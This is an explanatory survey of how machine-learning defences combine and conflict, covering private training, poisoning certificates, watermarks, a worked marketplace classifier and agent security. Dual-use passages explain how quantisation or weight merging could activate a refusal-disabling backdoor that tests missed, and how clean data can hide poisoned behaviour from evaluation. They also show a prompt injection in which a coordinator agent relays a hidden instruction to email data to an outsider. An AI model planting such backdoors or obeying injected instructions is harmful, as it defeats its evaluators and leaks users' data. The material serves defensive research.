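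*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, conjectures that the underlying causes are overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data. Its memorisation of a record is the probability that it gives the record's label after training with the record, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. For a patched image with a wrong label, these probabilities might be 90% and 10%. Differential privacy directly limits the difference. With ε = 1 and the second probability still at 10%, the first could be at most about 27%, so a private model cannot reliably carry a watermark that depends on one such image.

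A watermark or backdoor made of many records is a different case. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring how a defence affects risks it was not designed to address. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify 67,349 extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. Some extracts contained a meaningless word and were given the attacker's chosen label. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model then assigned that label to text containing the word.

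| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

A developer who tested only the first row would conclude that private training stops backdoors, and one who tested only the last would conclude that it is useless against them. Even the 2.0% is a measurement rather than a guarantee, because at ε = 1 the formal limit on poisoning becomes vacuous long before 67 records are poisoned.

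### Four questions for predicting a conflict

A simple rule for avoiding conflicts is to choose defences that act at different stages. Adversarial training and watermarks show why this fails: the owner adds the watermark before training, and adversarial training then suppresses it. Duddu and colleagues replaced the rule with Def\Con, a short series of questions about the order and workings of two defences:

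1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the second defence change the whole model or every record? If so, expect a conflict, because it will overwrite the work of the first. If not, expect none.
3. Does the first defence use something that is normally an attack, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, expect no conflict.
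4. Does the second defence protect against that attack? If so, expect a conflict. If not, expect none.

Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations that other researchers had already tested, compared with 40% for the rule about stages. On 30 new combinations, Def\Con scored 86% and the rule scored 36%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs predicted correctly and the share of conflicting pairs predicted correctly, so random guessing would score 50%. The rule scored below 50% because it predicted none of the conflicts and also rejected some pairs that worked.

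The 30 new combinations are the better test, because Duddu and colleagues had refined the questions using earlier studies. In 13 of them, one of the defences was an explanation or a fingerprint, which leaves the model unchanged and so seldom conflicts with another defence. Def\Con identified every compatible pair but missed three of the eight conflicts. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the three missed conflicts and raised the score from 81% to 86%. The table gives four of the results, the first three from pictures of clothing and the last from pictures of faces.

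| First defence | Second defence | Def\Con's prediction | Effect of adding the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark built on a backdoor | Fine-tuning on clean data | Conflict | Watermark recognition fell from 99.9% to 10.2% |
| Adversarial training | Pruning, which removes suspicious parts of the model | No conflict | Accuracy under attack fell from 76.6% to 46.0% |
| Private training | Watermark in the model's answers | No conflict | ε stayed at 1.36, and stolen copies always carried the watermark |
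| Training for equal treatment of groups | Fingerprint that identifies stolen copies | No conflict | The fingerprint test no longer gave a significant result |

Def\Con did not identify the conflict between adversarial training and pruning because adversarial training does not use an attack in the sense of question 3. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same weights store the backdoor and make the model robust to manipulated inputs, so pruning them to remove the backdoor also reduces robustness. The questions do not cover this kind of overlap.

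They also say that changes to the training data use none of the privacy budget if the developer then trains with differential privacy. That holds for a fixed change to each record, but the experiment with 256 near-duplicates shows that it can fail for filters that compare records with each other.

### Order, stage and implementation

The Landseer system, which Sharma and colleagues presented in May 2026, tests combinations of defences instead of predicting their results. Of the 35 published defences they surveyed, 11 had no public code, four were for tables of data instead of images, and six would not run because of bugs. They replicated the other 14, sometimes after minor repairs, and used 11 of these in about 700 combinations.

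Sharma and colleagues compared their results for 15 pairs with earlier studies. The findings matched for 12 pairs, including adversarial training and watermarks, which conflict. Sharma and colleagues also confirmed that removing backdoors after adversarial training causes a conflict, which Def\Con had failed to predict.

They contradicted earlier work on the other three pairs, although for one of them a further study supported their result:

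- **Adversarial training and fingerprints.** Landseer found a conflict where Szyller and Asokan had found none. The earlier experiment used another form of adversarial training, and reported whether the fingerprint survived but not whether the model still resisted attacks.
- **Private training and fingerprints.** Landseer again found a conflict. It measures privacy by the success of a membership attack, while the earlier experiment reported the model's accuracy.
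- **Adversarial training and explanations.** Def\Con had predicted that the two would work together, but in Landseer the explanations got worse. The two teams used different explanation methods, models and images.

In these results, "conflict" means that a measured score worsened by more than a set threshold, which can happen without any formal guarantee being lost. For instance, fingerprinting leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot raise the ε of a privately trained model.

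Whether two defences conflict can also depend on the stage at which one of them acts. Adversarial training conflicted with a defence that removed the effects of suspicious data after training. When the developer instead removed the suspicious records before training, both defences performed better together than alone. Watermarks similarly survived the removal of suspicious records before training, but not a clean-up of the finished model.

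The order in which defences were applied mattered in some larger combinations. With only a watermark and a filter for suspicious records, both applied before training, it did not matter which came first. Once Sharma and colleagues added adversarial training, the watermark worked much better if the filter came first. This is a problem for Def\Con, which assesses three or more defences by checking them in pairs. Duddu and colleagues tested five sets of three defences that had passed these checks, and all five worked, but they did not look for sets that would pass the checks and still fail.

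All of Landseer's results come from one small image classifier, ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, with fixed settings for each defence. Some of the conflicts might disappear with other settings, as one of Def\Con's did, and new ones might appear in a language model.

### Changes after testing

A company may also fine-tune a model to teach it a new task, or prune it to make it run faster, without thinking of either as a security measure. In the experiments by Duddu and colleagues, these steps erased a watermark and removed much of a model's resistance to attack. An evaluation done before such a change is therefore weak evidence about the model that customers use.

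Quantisation can even activate behaviour that no test of the original model could trigger. Suppose one unit in a network computes

ReLU(0.6a + 0.6b + 0.6c + 0.6d − 3),

where a, b, c and d measure four features of the input on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four terms never add up to more than 2.4, so the unit's output is always zero. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives

ReLU(a + b + c + d − 3),

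which equals 1 when all four features are fully present. If that output switched off the model's refusals, the quantised model would have a backdoor that the tested one did not. Real quantisation uses finer steps, but a dishonest developer who knows the rounding rule could in principle choose weights that round in a convenient direction.

Merging has a similar problem. Engineers merge models by averaging their weights, usually to combine their skills. Suppose a feature x affects a model's output only through the term w2 × ReLU(w1 × x). Model A has w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, while model B has w1 = 0 and w2 = 2, so neither model's output depends on x. Averaging them sets both weights to 1, so the term equals x whenever x is positive. The merged model's output therefore depends on x, even if someone had correctly proved that A's and B's outputs do not.

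Adding clean data could also hide the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. Suppose every poisoned example contains a certain word and a harmful answer. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone might give harmful answers to everything, which an ordinary test would reveal. If the developer adds clean examples without the word, the model could learn to give harmful answers only when the word appears, and would then pass the test.

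Under the post-processing rule, a differential privacy guarantee for the original records still holds after the model is quantised, merged or fine-tuned on other people's data, as long as the developer counts every later use of those records towards the total privacy loss. Other guarantees need a new proof or test after each change.

### Predicting conflicts or testing for them

Def\Con's questions take minutes to answer and need no computing. They also give a reason for each predicted conflict, which helps a developer choose a replacement. But even after settings were adjusted, the method missed two of seven conflicts, and a developer who trusted it would have released models with a broken defence.

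Testing can reveal conflicts that nobody has thought of, but the number of tests grows quickly. The 35 defences in Landseer's survey form 595 pairs and 6,545 sets of three, before counting different orders. Trying four settings for each defence would require 9,520 tests for the pairs alone. Landseer saves time by reusing steps that several combinations share, but this helps little when a model takes weeks to train.

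It makes sense to use the questions to discard combinations that are likely to fail, and then test the rest on the actual model. The tests should include several strengths of attack, because attacks with 67 and 3,367 poisoned records led to opposite conclusions about private training. The developer should repeat the tests after the last change to the model.

The reasoning behind Def\Con would not have reliably caught the failure with near-duplicates, because it treats changes to the data before private training as harmless. A standard membership attack would probably have missed it too. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried one on models trained without privacy noise, it found 6.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, whether or not the developer had removed exact duplicates. An attack designed to exploit the deduplication filter found 99.6%. A developer who claims a particular ε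 therefore has to trace how one collected record can affect every later step, including steps that seem routine.

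## One pipeline worked through from data to deployment

This example is invented, but it uses real formulas. An online marketplace wants a classifier that spots photographs of banned goods such as weapons. It trains the classifier on ten million labelled photographs that users uploaded. Many show the inside of people's homes, so privacy matters. Arms dealers have a motive to upload misleading photographs before training and to alter the photographs in their own listings afterwards.

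### Data and training

The company hashes each photograph with its label and uses the hash to assign it to one of 50 disjoint parts, each with about 200,000 photographs. It trains one model per part with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8. By parallel composition, the 50 models together also have ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8.

Voting needs repeatable training, which *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) achieved by sorting the records in each part and fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Private training, however, needs noise that nobody can predict. The company can meet both requirements by drawing a secret random seed for each part before it sees the data. An unchanged part then always gives the same model, and outsiders can't reconstruct the noise.

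The list of assumptions starts with these:

- The rule that assigns a photograph to a part depends only on that photograph and its label.
- The seeds are random and secret, and nobody can tell the generated noise from true randomness.
- The company did not use the ten million photographs to choose its training settings.
- The unit of privacy is one photograph. A user who uploaded 20 has a guarantee of only ε = 20.

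### Counting the votes

For one listing, 42 models vote "weapon" and 8 vote "harmless". The label is safe against

floor((42 − 8 − 1)/2) = 16

added or deleted photographs, after which "weapon" still wins by 26 to 24. The label survives only 8 changed photographs, since each of those counts twice. Dealers who know the hash rule can aim each bad photograph at a different part, but the count already allows for that.

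The count also assumes that one bad photograph among 200,000 can control a model, which is very pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand. This gives much larger certificates, sometimes with far fewer parts. However, the exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide networks and for attackers who change nothing except labels.

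### Two valid certificates that fail together

To protect against altered listings, the company has each model vote by randomised smoothing, with 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph and σ = 0.5. A model passes at the company's chosen radius of 0.5 if the company can show that at least 84.1% of all possible noisy copies would get the model's label. Suppose the vote is still 42 to 8 and 36 of the 42 models pass. The other six might change their votes if a dealer alters the photograph within that radius.

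If dealers only poison the data, "weapon" still wins with 16 bad photographs. If they only alter the listing, "weapon" wins by at least 36 to 14. But if they do both, they could take 16 votes by poisoning and six more by altering the photograph, and "harmless" would win by 30 to 20.

Each certificate assumes that the other attack does not happen. The smoothing certificate applies only to the models the company trained, and poisoning would produce different ones. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) presents an attack that uses poisoned data designed to reduce a smoothed model's certified robustness. The voting certificate assumes that the photograph is unaltered. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting can still stop a backdoor if the trigger works only on models trained on poisoned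 data. The company can't rely on that, because it has no proof that the six models would ignore the dealer's alteration.

### A joint certificate

Suppose dealers add or delete k photographs and also alter the listing within the radius.

1. Treat the 14 models that did not pass for "weapon" as hostile, meaning that they all vote for whatever label the dealers want.
2. The bad photographs change at most k parts. A passing model whose part is unchanged is exactly the same model as before, so its smoothing certificate still holds.
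3. At least 36 − k models therefore vote "weapon", and at most 14 + k vote for any other label.

"Weapon" wins if 36 − k is greater than 14 + k, so the label is safe against up to 10 bad photographs together with the altered listing.

Each model's radius comes from a sample and is wrong with probability at most 10^-4. By the union bound, the joint certificate fails with probability at most 50 × 10^-4 = 0.005. The bound counts all 50 models because the company finds out which ones pass only after drawing the samples. The 0.005 applies to each listing, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 10,000 listings is at most 50. Checking one listing takes 50,000 model runs.

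Smoothing adds two assumptions:

- The company draws fresh noise for every listing, and dealers can't predict it.
- The alteration has a length of at most 0.5, which excludes most rotations, crops and stickers.

### Published joint certificates

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, use almost the same argument. Their input certificates come from a relative of CROWN instead of noisy copies, so there is no sampling error. If N1 models have a certificate for the winning label, N2 have one for the runner-up and N3 have none, the tolerance is

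floor((N1 − N2 − N3 − 1)/2)

when ties count against the winner. With N1 = 36 and N2 + N3 = 14, this is 10 again.

With more than two labels, the published formula can overstate the protection, because it chooses the runner-up by counting certified and uncertified votes together. Suppose that, of the eight dissenting models, five cast uncertified votes for "toy" and three cast certified votes for "harmless". "Toy" is then the runner-up, so N2 = 0, N3 = 11 and the formula gives 12. But after 12 bad photographs and an alteration, "harmless" could have 3 + 11 + 12 = 26 votes against 24 for "weapon". Setting N2 to the largest number of certified votes for any losing label corrects the tolerance to 10.

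The marketplace never sees the clean data or the dealer's original photograph, but it doesn't need them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clean versions would have given the same label if they are within the certified distances of the tampered ones.

PECAN's most useful test is on malware. The attackers poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 600,000 programs and changed up to three of the 2,351 features of each malicious program in the test. The defences could abstain when they could not certify a prediction.

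| Defence | Malware that passed as harmless | Malware with no answer | Correct answers on untampered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | none | 98.4% |
| Voting alone | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| Input certificates alone | 6.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

PECAN let the least malware through but correctly classified fewer than half of the untampered programs. It divided the data among 3,000 models, so each learned from only about 200 programs. The 2.2% of malware that still got through probably reflects ordinary mistakes, since a valid certificate only guarantees the answer that clean data would have given, even if that answer is wrong. Larger images are also a problem because certification is slow. With a stronger verification tool, certifying one small photograph across 100 models took 42 minutes.

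Earlier joint certificates relied on noise in the training data. *RAB* (2020) smooths both the training set and the input, which requires training on many noisy copies of the dataset. According to Levine and Feizi, its largest certificate covered a total change of two pixels across a training set of 13,007 images of digits. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that smoothing had limited effectiveness against backdoors. *BagFlip*, a later noise-based method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, needed eight hours to prepare a lookup table for images of digits, while PECAN calculates a tolerance from the vote counts almost instantly.

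Another approach calculates limits on how far poisoned data can move the weights during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tried this on medical eye scans with an attacker who was equally strong during and after training. Even without poisoning, changing each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

The newest method found is by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. It treats picking one of N models at random and adding noise to the input as a single random process, then analyses that process with the mathematics of differential privacy. If attackers change R records, the process has

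δ = R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b,

where δ_b is the value for the input noise alone. With probability R/N, the process picks a model that the attackers may control. Otherwise, only the input noise matters.

This method pools the answers of all the models, which can be better or worse than counting models separately. If the 36 passing models label 95% of noisy copies "weapon", the next six label 70% that way and the remaining eight 10%, the pooled share is 78.4%. With two labels, a radius of 0.5 requires 84.1% even without poisoning, so pooling gives no certificate, while counting gives one that tolerates 10 bad photographs. If 25 models labelled 90% of copies "weapon" and the other 25 labelled 80% that way, the pooled share of 85% would be enough to cover an altered listing, but counting would give 25 against 25 and no certificate.

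The framework of Saxena and colleagues also works with DP-SGD, without splitting the dataset. In that case, the developer has to train many models to estimate how often each label wins. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Adding a duplicate filter

To remove spam, the marketplace now computes a coarse fingerprint of each photograph, such as a blurred thumbnail, and drops every photograph whose fingerprint occurs ten or more times. If nine photographs share a fingerprint, uploading a tenth removes all nine, so one raw record can change up to nine training records. The similarity filter in the experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues had no limit on how many training records one raw record could change.

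By group privacy, the guarantee for one uploaded photograph weakens to ε = 9 and

δ = 9 × e^8 × 10^-8 ≈ 2.7 × 10^-4.

At a 1% false positive rate, the limit on the share of members an attacker can identify rises from 2.7% to 99.99%. The new δ is about 2,700 times the maximum that Abadi and colleagues recommend for ten million records.

The joint certificate still tolerates 10 changes to the training data, but each upload can now cause up to 9, so it tolerates only floor(10/9) = 1 bad upload.

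Experts can overlook group effects too. Saxena and colleagues found that an earlier poisoning certificate for DP-SGD relied on the false assumption that changing a group of records could shift the sum of gradients no further than changing a single record.

The marketplace can restore the poisoning tolerance by assigning photographs to parts by fingerprint instead of by full content. All nine affected photographs are then in the same part, so one upload changes at most one vote. This does not help privacy, because the training data for that part's model still changes by nine records. To improve privacy, the company can keep the photograph with the lowest hash for each fingerprint instead of dropping the whole group. A new upload then changes at most two records, by replacing the kept photograph. The table assumes the votes stay the same.

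| Filter and assignment to parts | ε | δ | Bad uploads tolerated, with an altered listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, parts by content | 1 | 10^-8 | 10 |
| Drop groups of ten or more, parts by content | 9 | 2.7 × 10^-4 | 1 |
| Drop groups of ten or more, parts by fingerprint | 9 | 2.7 × 10^-4 | 10 |
| Keep one per fingerprint, parts by fingerprint | 2 | 5.4 × 10^-8 | 10 |

The filter adds the assumption that the limit of nine, or two, holds for every possible dataset. The company has to prove this from the filter's rules, because testing the filter on typical uploads would miss the worst case.

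### Compressing the weights

Before release, the company quantises all 50 models. Some quantisation methods run sample inputs through the model to decide how to round. If the company uses public photographs as the sample inputs, ε and δ stay the same by the post-processing rule.

The company also has to round each model separately. If it calculated one rounding scale from all 50 models, a single bad photograph could affect every released model, and the voting argument would fail.

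Even with separate rounding, the company has to recount the votes and recompute every radius, because rounding can change any model's answers. Suppose only 34 models now pass for "weapon". The joint tolerance is then floor((34 − 16 − 1)/2) = 8 changed parts. With the original filter and parts assigned by content, one upload can change nine parts, so the certificate no longer tolerates even one bad upload. If parts are assigned by fingerprint instead, it tolerates eight bad uploads.

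The signed records for the data and training are still valid, but they describe the original weights. Any signature or test report that contains the hash of those weights no longer matches the released files. *Attestable Audits* (2025), for example, describes a system that runs safety tests inside a TEE and includes the hash of the weights in the signed result. The company would have to repeat such an audit on the compressed models.

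It also needs a new signed record that links the old hashes, the rounding program and the new hashes. A 2025 talk at SciPy, a scientific software conference, proposed extending the OpenSSF Model Signing project so that a single manifest covers models, datasets and related files. That would make it easier to notice when this link is missing.

### What an auditor would ask for

| Stage | Evidence |
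|---|---|
| Data collection | An append-only log of uploads, and a random sample that the auditor draws |
| Data processing | The filter, the fingerprint rule and the proof of its limit, with a rerun to compare hashes |
| Training | Attestations or proofs that each model used only its own part, with the promised clipping and noise; the privacy calculation; a list of all runs |
| Evaluation | Results on photographs that the auditor revealed after the company committed to the weights |
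| Conversion | The rounding program, the hashes before and after, and the new votes and radii |
| Serving | Attestations that the servers run the released files and draw fresh noise |

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers release data partitions and random seeds where possible, and that organisations keep privacy-accounting reports, data-use records and signed checkpoints. The marketplace's seeds must stay secret, so the company should reveal them only inside a TEE or use them in a zero-knowledge proof.

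The auditor should also keep checking after release. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for every stage, including proofs of live accuracy and model drift, a gradual change in how well the model fits its inputs.

The auditor should choose the test photographs because a correct proof about forged data is worthless. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine published methods for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged data. The cryptography was sound, but a certificate did not ensure that the model had the certified property on real data.

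The joint certificate assumes that at most 10 uploads are bad, which the company cannot establish by calculation. To check it by random sampling, with a 1% chance of failure, reviewers would have to inspect about 3.4 million of the ten million photographs, or nine million if the tolerance were one. They would also have to recognise every bad photograph they inspected, although a skilled attacker would make it look ordinary.

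The company also can't calculate whether dealers will keep their alterations within a length of 0.5, whether someone has copied the seeds or opened a server, or whether the original labels were right. If users had labelled a new type of gun "harmless" by mistake, all 50 models might agree on the wrong answer, and the joint certificate would still tolerate 24 bad photographs.

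## Which techniques have which properties

The online marketplace had to combine private training, voting, smoothing and signed records because each has different strengths. The table below rates these and ten other techniques on the four properties, using these rules:

- Yes: the technique has the property by itself, for models of a size that it can handle.
- Partly: it has the property for only part of its claim, or only if the checker trusts a supplier or has access to more than the finished model.
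- No: the evidence is a measured score or a failed attack, or there is none.

The verdicts apply to the guarantee each technique is meant to provide. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can have all four properties as a guarantee that a computation was done correctly, even if the resulting model is dangerous.

| Technique | Stage covered | Composable | Quantifiable | Verifiable | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
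| Private training | Training | Yes: privacy losses add up | Yes: ε and δ | Yes: published theorem | Partly: attacks expose some faulty code |
| Randomised smoothing | Serving | Partly: needs a joint count with voting | Yes: radius and error rate | Yes: published theorem | Partly: users can't see the noise |
| Partition voting | Training | Partly: needs a joint count with smoothing | Yes: number of bad records | Yes: counting argument | Partly: checkers need the training records |
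| Bound propagation | Evaluation | Partly: lapses when the weights change | Yes: limits on the outputs | Yes: sound proof | Yes: anyone with the weights can rerun it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Data processing to serving | Yes: commitments link proofs | Yes: chance that a false proof passes | Yes: mathematical proof | Yes: anyone can check the proof |
| Re-execution | Data processing to serving | Yes: matching hashes link steps | Partly: no safe tolerance for noisy training | Partly: exact only for repeatable steps | Partly: checkers need the data and code |
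| TEEs | Data processing to serving | Yes: signed hashes link stages | No: unknown chance of a broken chip | Partly: depends on the maker | Partly: depends on the maker |
| Signed provenance | All | Yes: hashes link records | No: no limit on harm | Partly: proves who signed, not what is true | Partly: misses unlogged events |
| Adversarial training | Training | No: later changes can undo it | No: measured score | No: no proof | Partly: outsiders can repeat the attacks |
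| Watermarks and fingerprints | Training and after release | No: other defences can disrupt them | Partly: false alarms only | Partly: false alarms only | Partly: the owner must reveal secret inputs |
| Federated learning | Data collection and training | No: no known loss to add up | No: unknown leakage | No: no proof | No: users can't see what the server does |
| Information-flow control for agents | Serving | Partly: labels must pass between agents | Partly: can cap some influence in bits | Yes: proof for direct flows | Partly: checkers need the policies and logs |
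| Backdoor scanning | Evaluation | No: later changes need a new scan | No: rates for known backdoors | No: a clean scan proves nothing | Partly: outsiders can repeat the scan |
| Safety training with red-teaming | Training and evaluation | No: fine-tuning can undo it | No: the rate depends on the attackers | No: no exact claim | Partly: outsiders can repeat the attacks |

### Adversarial training

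The developer makes the manipulated images for adversarial training by searching for the small changes to each training image that most increase the model's error. This search is an attack, so the model learns to resist attacks of that kind.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for one such model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The model labelled 86.4% of unaltered images correctly, 60.4% under the weakest attack and 48.1% under the strongest. A better attack could only lower the 48.1%, so that figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, not the lower limit a buyer needs.

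Developers have often overestimated this kind of robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the inventors of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, retested more than 50 defended models and found that most of the published scores were over ten percentage points too high.

Certified training does give a lower limit on robust accuracy. The developer uses bound propagation to calculate a limit on the error over all permitted changes, and trains the model to reduce that limit (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). A verification tool can then prove that a certain share of test images is safe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that this share can never exceed the model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

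### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner trains a watermark into the model, but makes a fingerprint by recording how the unchanged model answers unusual inputs. In both cases, the owner checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers.

The owner can calculate the chance of accusing an innocent developer. Suppose the owner gives 20 secret images random labels, chosen from ten, and trains the model to return those labels. A model built without knowledge of them would have a 10% chance of matching each label, so it would match ten or more about once in 140,000 cases. The owner has to commit to the images and labels before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise a dishonest owner could pick images and labels that the suspect model already matches.

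There is no comparable number for how well a watermark resists removal. In the experiments on combined defences, watermarks survived some changes to the model but not others, so a claim that a watermark is hard to remove means little unless it lists the attacks the watermark survived.

Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectable backdoor can also serve as a mark of ownership. The trainer of a network in their restricted class can keep a secret input whose output is unusually close to the output for the all-zeros input. Anyone given the secret input can check this with two queries, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can feasibly find such an input. Once revealed, the input no longer proves ownership, but the trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove ownership repeatedly without revealing it. The theorem rules out forgery but does not cover a thief who alters the stolen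 model before it is checked.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Szyller objects that "gradients can leak your training data".

For example, suppose a model predicts a health score as w1 × age + w2 × dose + b, and a hospital computes a gradient from one patient. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the prediction error times age for w1, the error times dose for w2, and the error alone for b. A server that receives 80, 6 and 2 can divide the first two numbers by the third and learn that the patient is 40 and takes a dose of 3. Larger models and batches make this harder, but they do not set a limit on what the server can learn.

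Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Suppose three phones have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 25, 40 and 9, the phones might send 4 + 25 + 40 = 69, 7 − 25 + 9 = −9 and 1 − 40 − 9 = −48. The server adds these to get the correct total, 12, without seeing any single update. But if the first two phones belong to the server's operator, the operator can subtract their updates from the total to recover the third.

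Only privacy noise limits what the total reveals, and the ε, the composition rules and the proof of private training all depend on it. Keeping data local is therefore not sufficient for a formal guarantee. It is also not necessary, because Google's newer keyboard system has a formal guarantee even though encrypted data leaves the phones.

### Information-flow control for agents

An AI agent uses tools to read emails, run programs or make payments, so a successful prompt injection can do damage. Information-flow control labels all the data and blocks uses that the labels forbid. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which track how sensitive the data is, from integrity labels, which track how trustworthy it is.

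When an agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Similarly, a plan based partly on an untrusted web page is itself untrusted. Under a strict policy, an agent that has read such a page can no longer send a payment.

CaMeL is one of two designs from 2025 that reduce this problem. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, processes the untrusted text. The program can pass the second model's answers to a tool, but the first model never receives them.

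*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the other design, FIDES. FIDES hides data from the planning model only if reading the data would restrict what the agent may do next. The planning model can also query the second model for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting, which limits a malicious email's influence on the plan to one bit.

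In a standard test, an agent based on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the injected attacks without protection and none with FIDES and its policies. But the protection also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks, from 75% to 59% for office work and from 98.8% to 52.5% for banking. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to stop.

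FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a formal property that covers only direct flows of data. An observer might still infer something from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Noninterference would cover this too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent could take almost no public actions after reading a secret. Under FIDES, an attacker can also still corrupt text without changing the plan, for instance by making an email summary come out empty.

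In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that secure agents can form an insecure team, much as McCullough's secure systems did. They connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the summary to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which included it, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email.

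The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data separately and to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when the agents were protected separately and never with the remedy. On a set of industrial tasks, protecting the agents separately lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the remedy lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, which suggests that stronger models cope better with the restrictions.

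The loss of usefulness can be much larger. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL that stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes the policies into account when it makes a plan, and it completed more tasks than earlier designs that enforced the same policies but did not plan around them.

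*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. The system runs each command in isolation, records which files and websites it reads, and holds back the command's changes to files until the labels have been checked. It checks each network request before sending it, because data that has left the machine cannot be recalled.

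The test of Flowsh assumed a worst-case attacker who takes full control of the model's output as soon as a hidden instruction reaches the model. The unprotected agent completed 94.1% of ordinary office tasks, and every attack succeeded. With Flowsh, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 58.8%. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

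When the agent could ask a person to approve blocked actions, it completed 88.2% of the tasks and made 1.2 requests per completed task. An agent that asked about every action whose safety its sandbox could not guarantee completed 96.1% but made 6.7 requests per task. Both results assume an approver who never makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of such requests in its coding tool and pay less attention as they receive more of them. Reducing the number of requests may therefore matter as much as completing more tasks.

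Somebody also has to write the policies and label the data. A proof that the agent obeys a policy is little help if the policy lets anyone in the company read the payroll. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a language model mixes text from many sources, so it is often unclear which parts should share a label.

### Backdoor scanning

A scanner searches a finished model for hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does:

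1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that someone used to poison them.
2. Find strings that recur in the output.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary questions, and look for signs of a trigger. The model's attention to the string should be largely separate from the question, and its answers should become less varied and differ from its usual ones.
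4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5.5% of the time.

Suppose one in 1,000 models in a public collection has a backdoor of the first kind. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 of them, a clean scan lowers the chance that a particular model has such a backdoor to about one in 8,000. This estimate doesn't hold if attackers switch to another kind of backdoor. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

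The scanner depends on a backdoored model having memorised its poisoning examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of this in one of their own backdoored models. They instead train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal values on ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ may be close to a trigger. This works without memorisation, but the defender needs a reference model that is actually clean.

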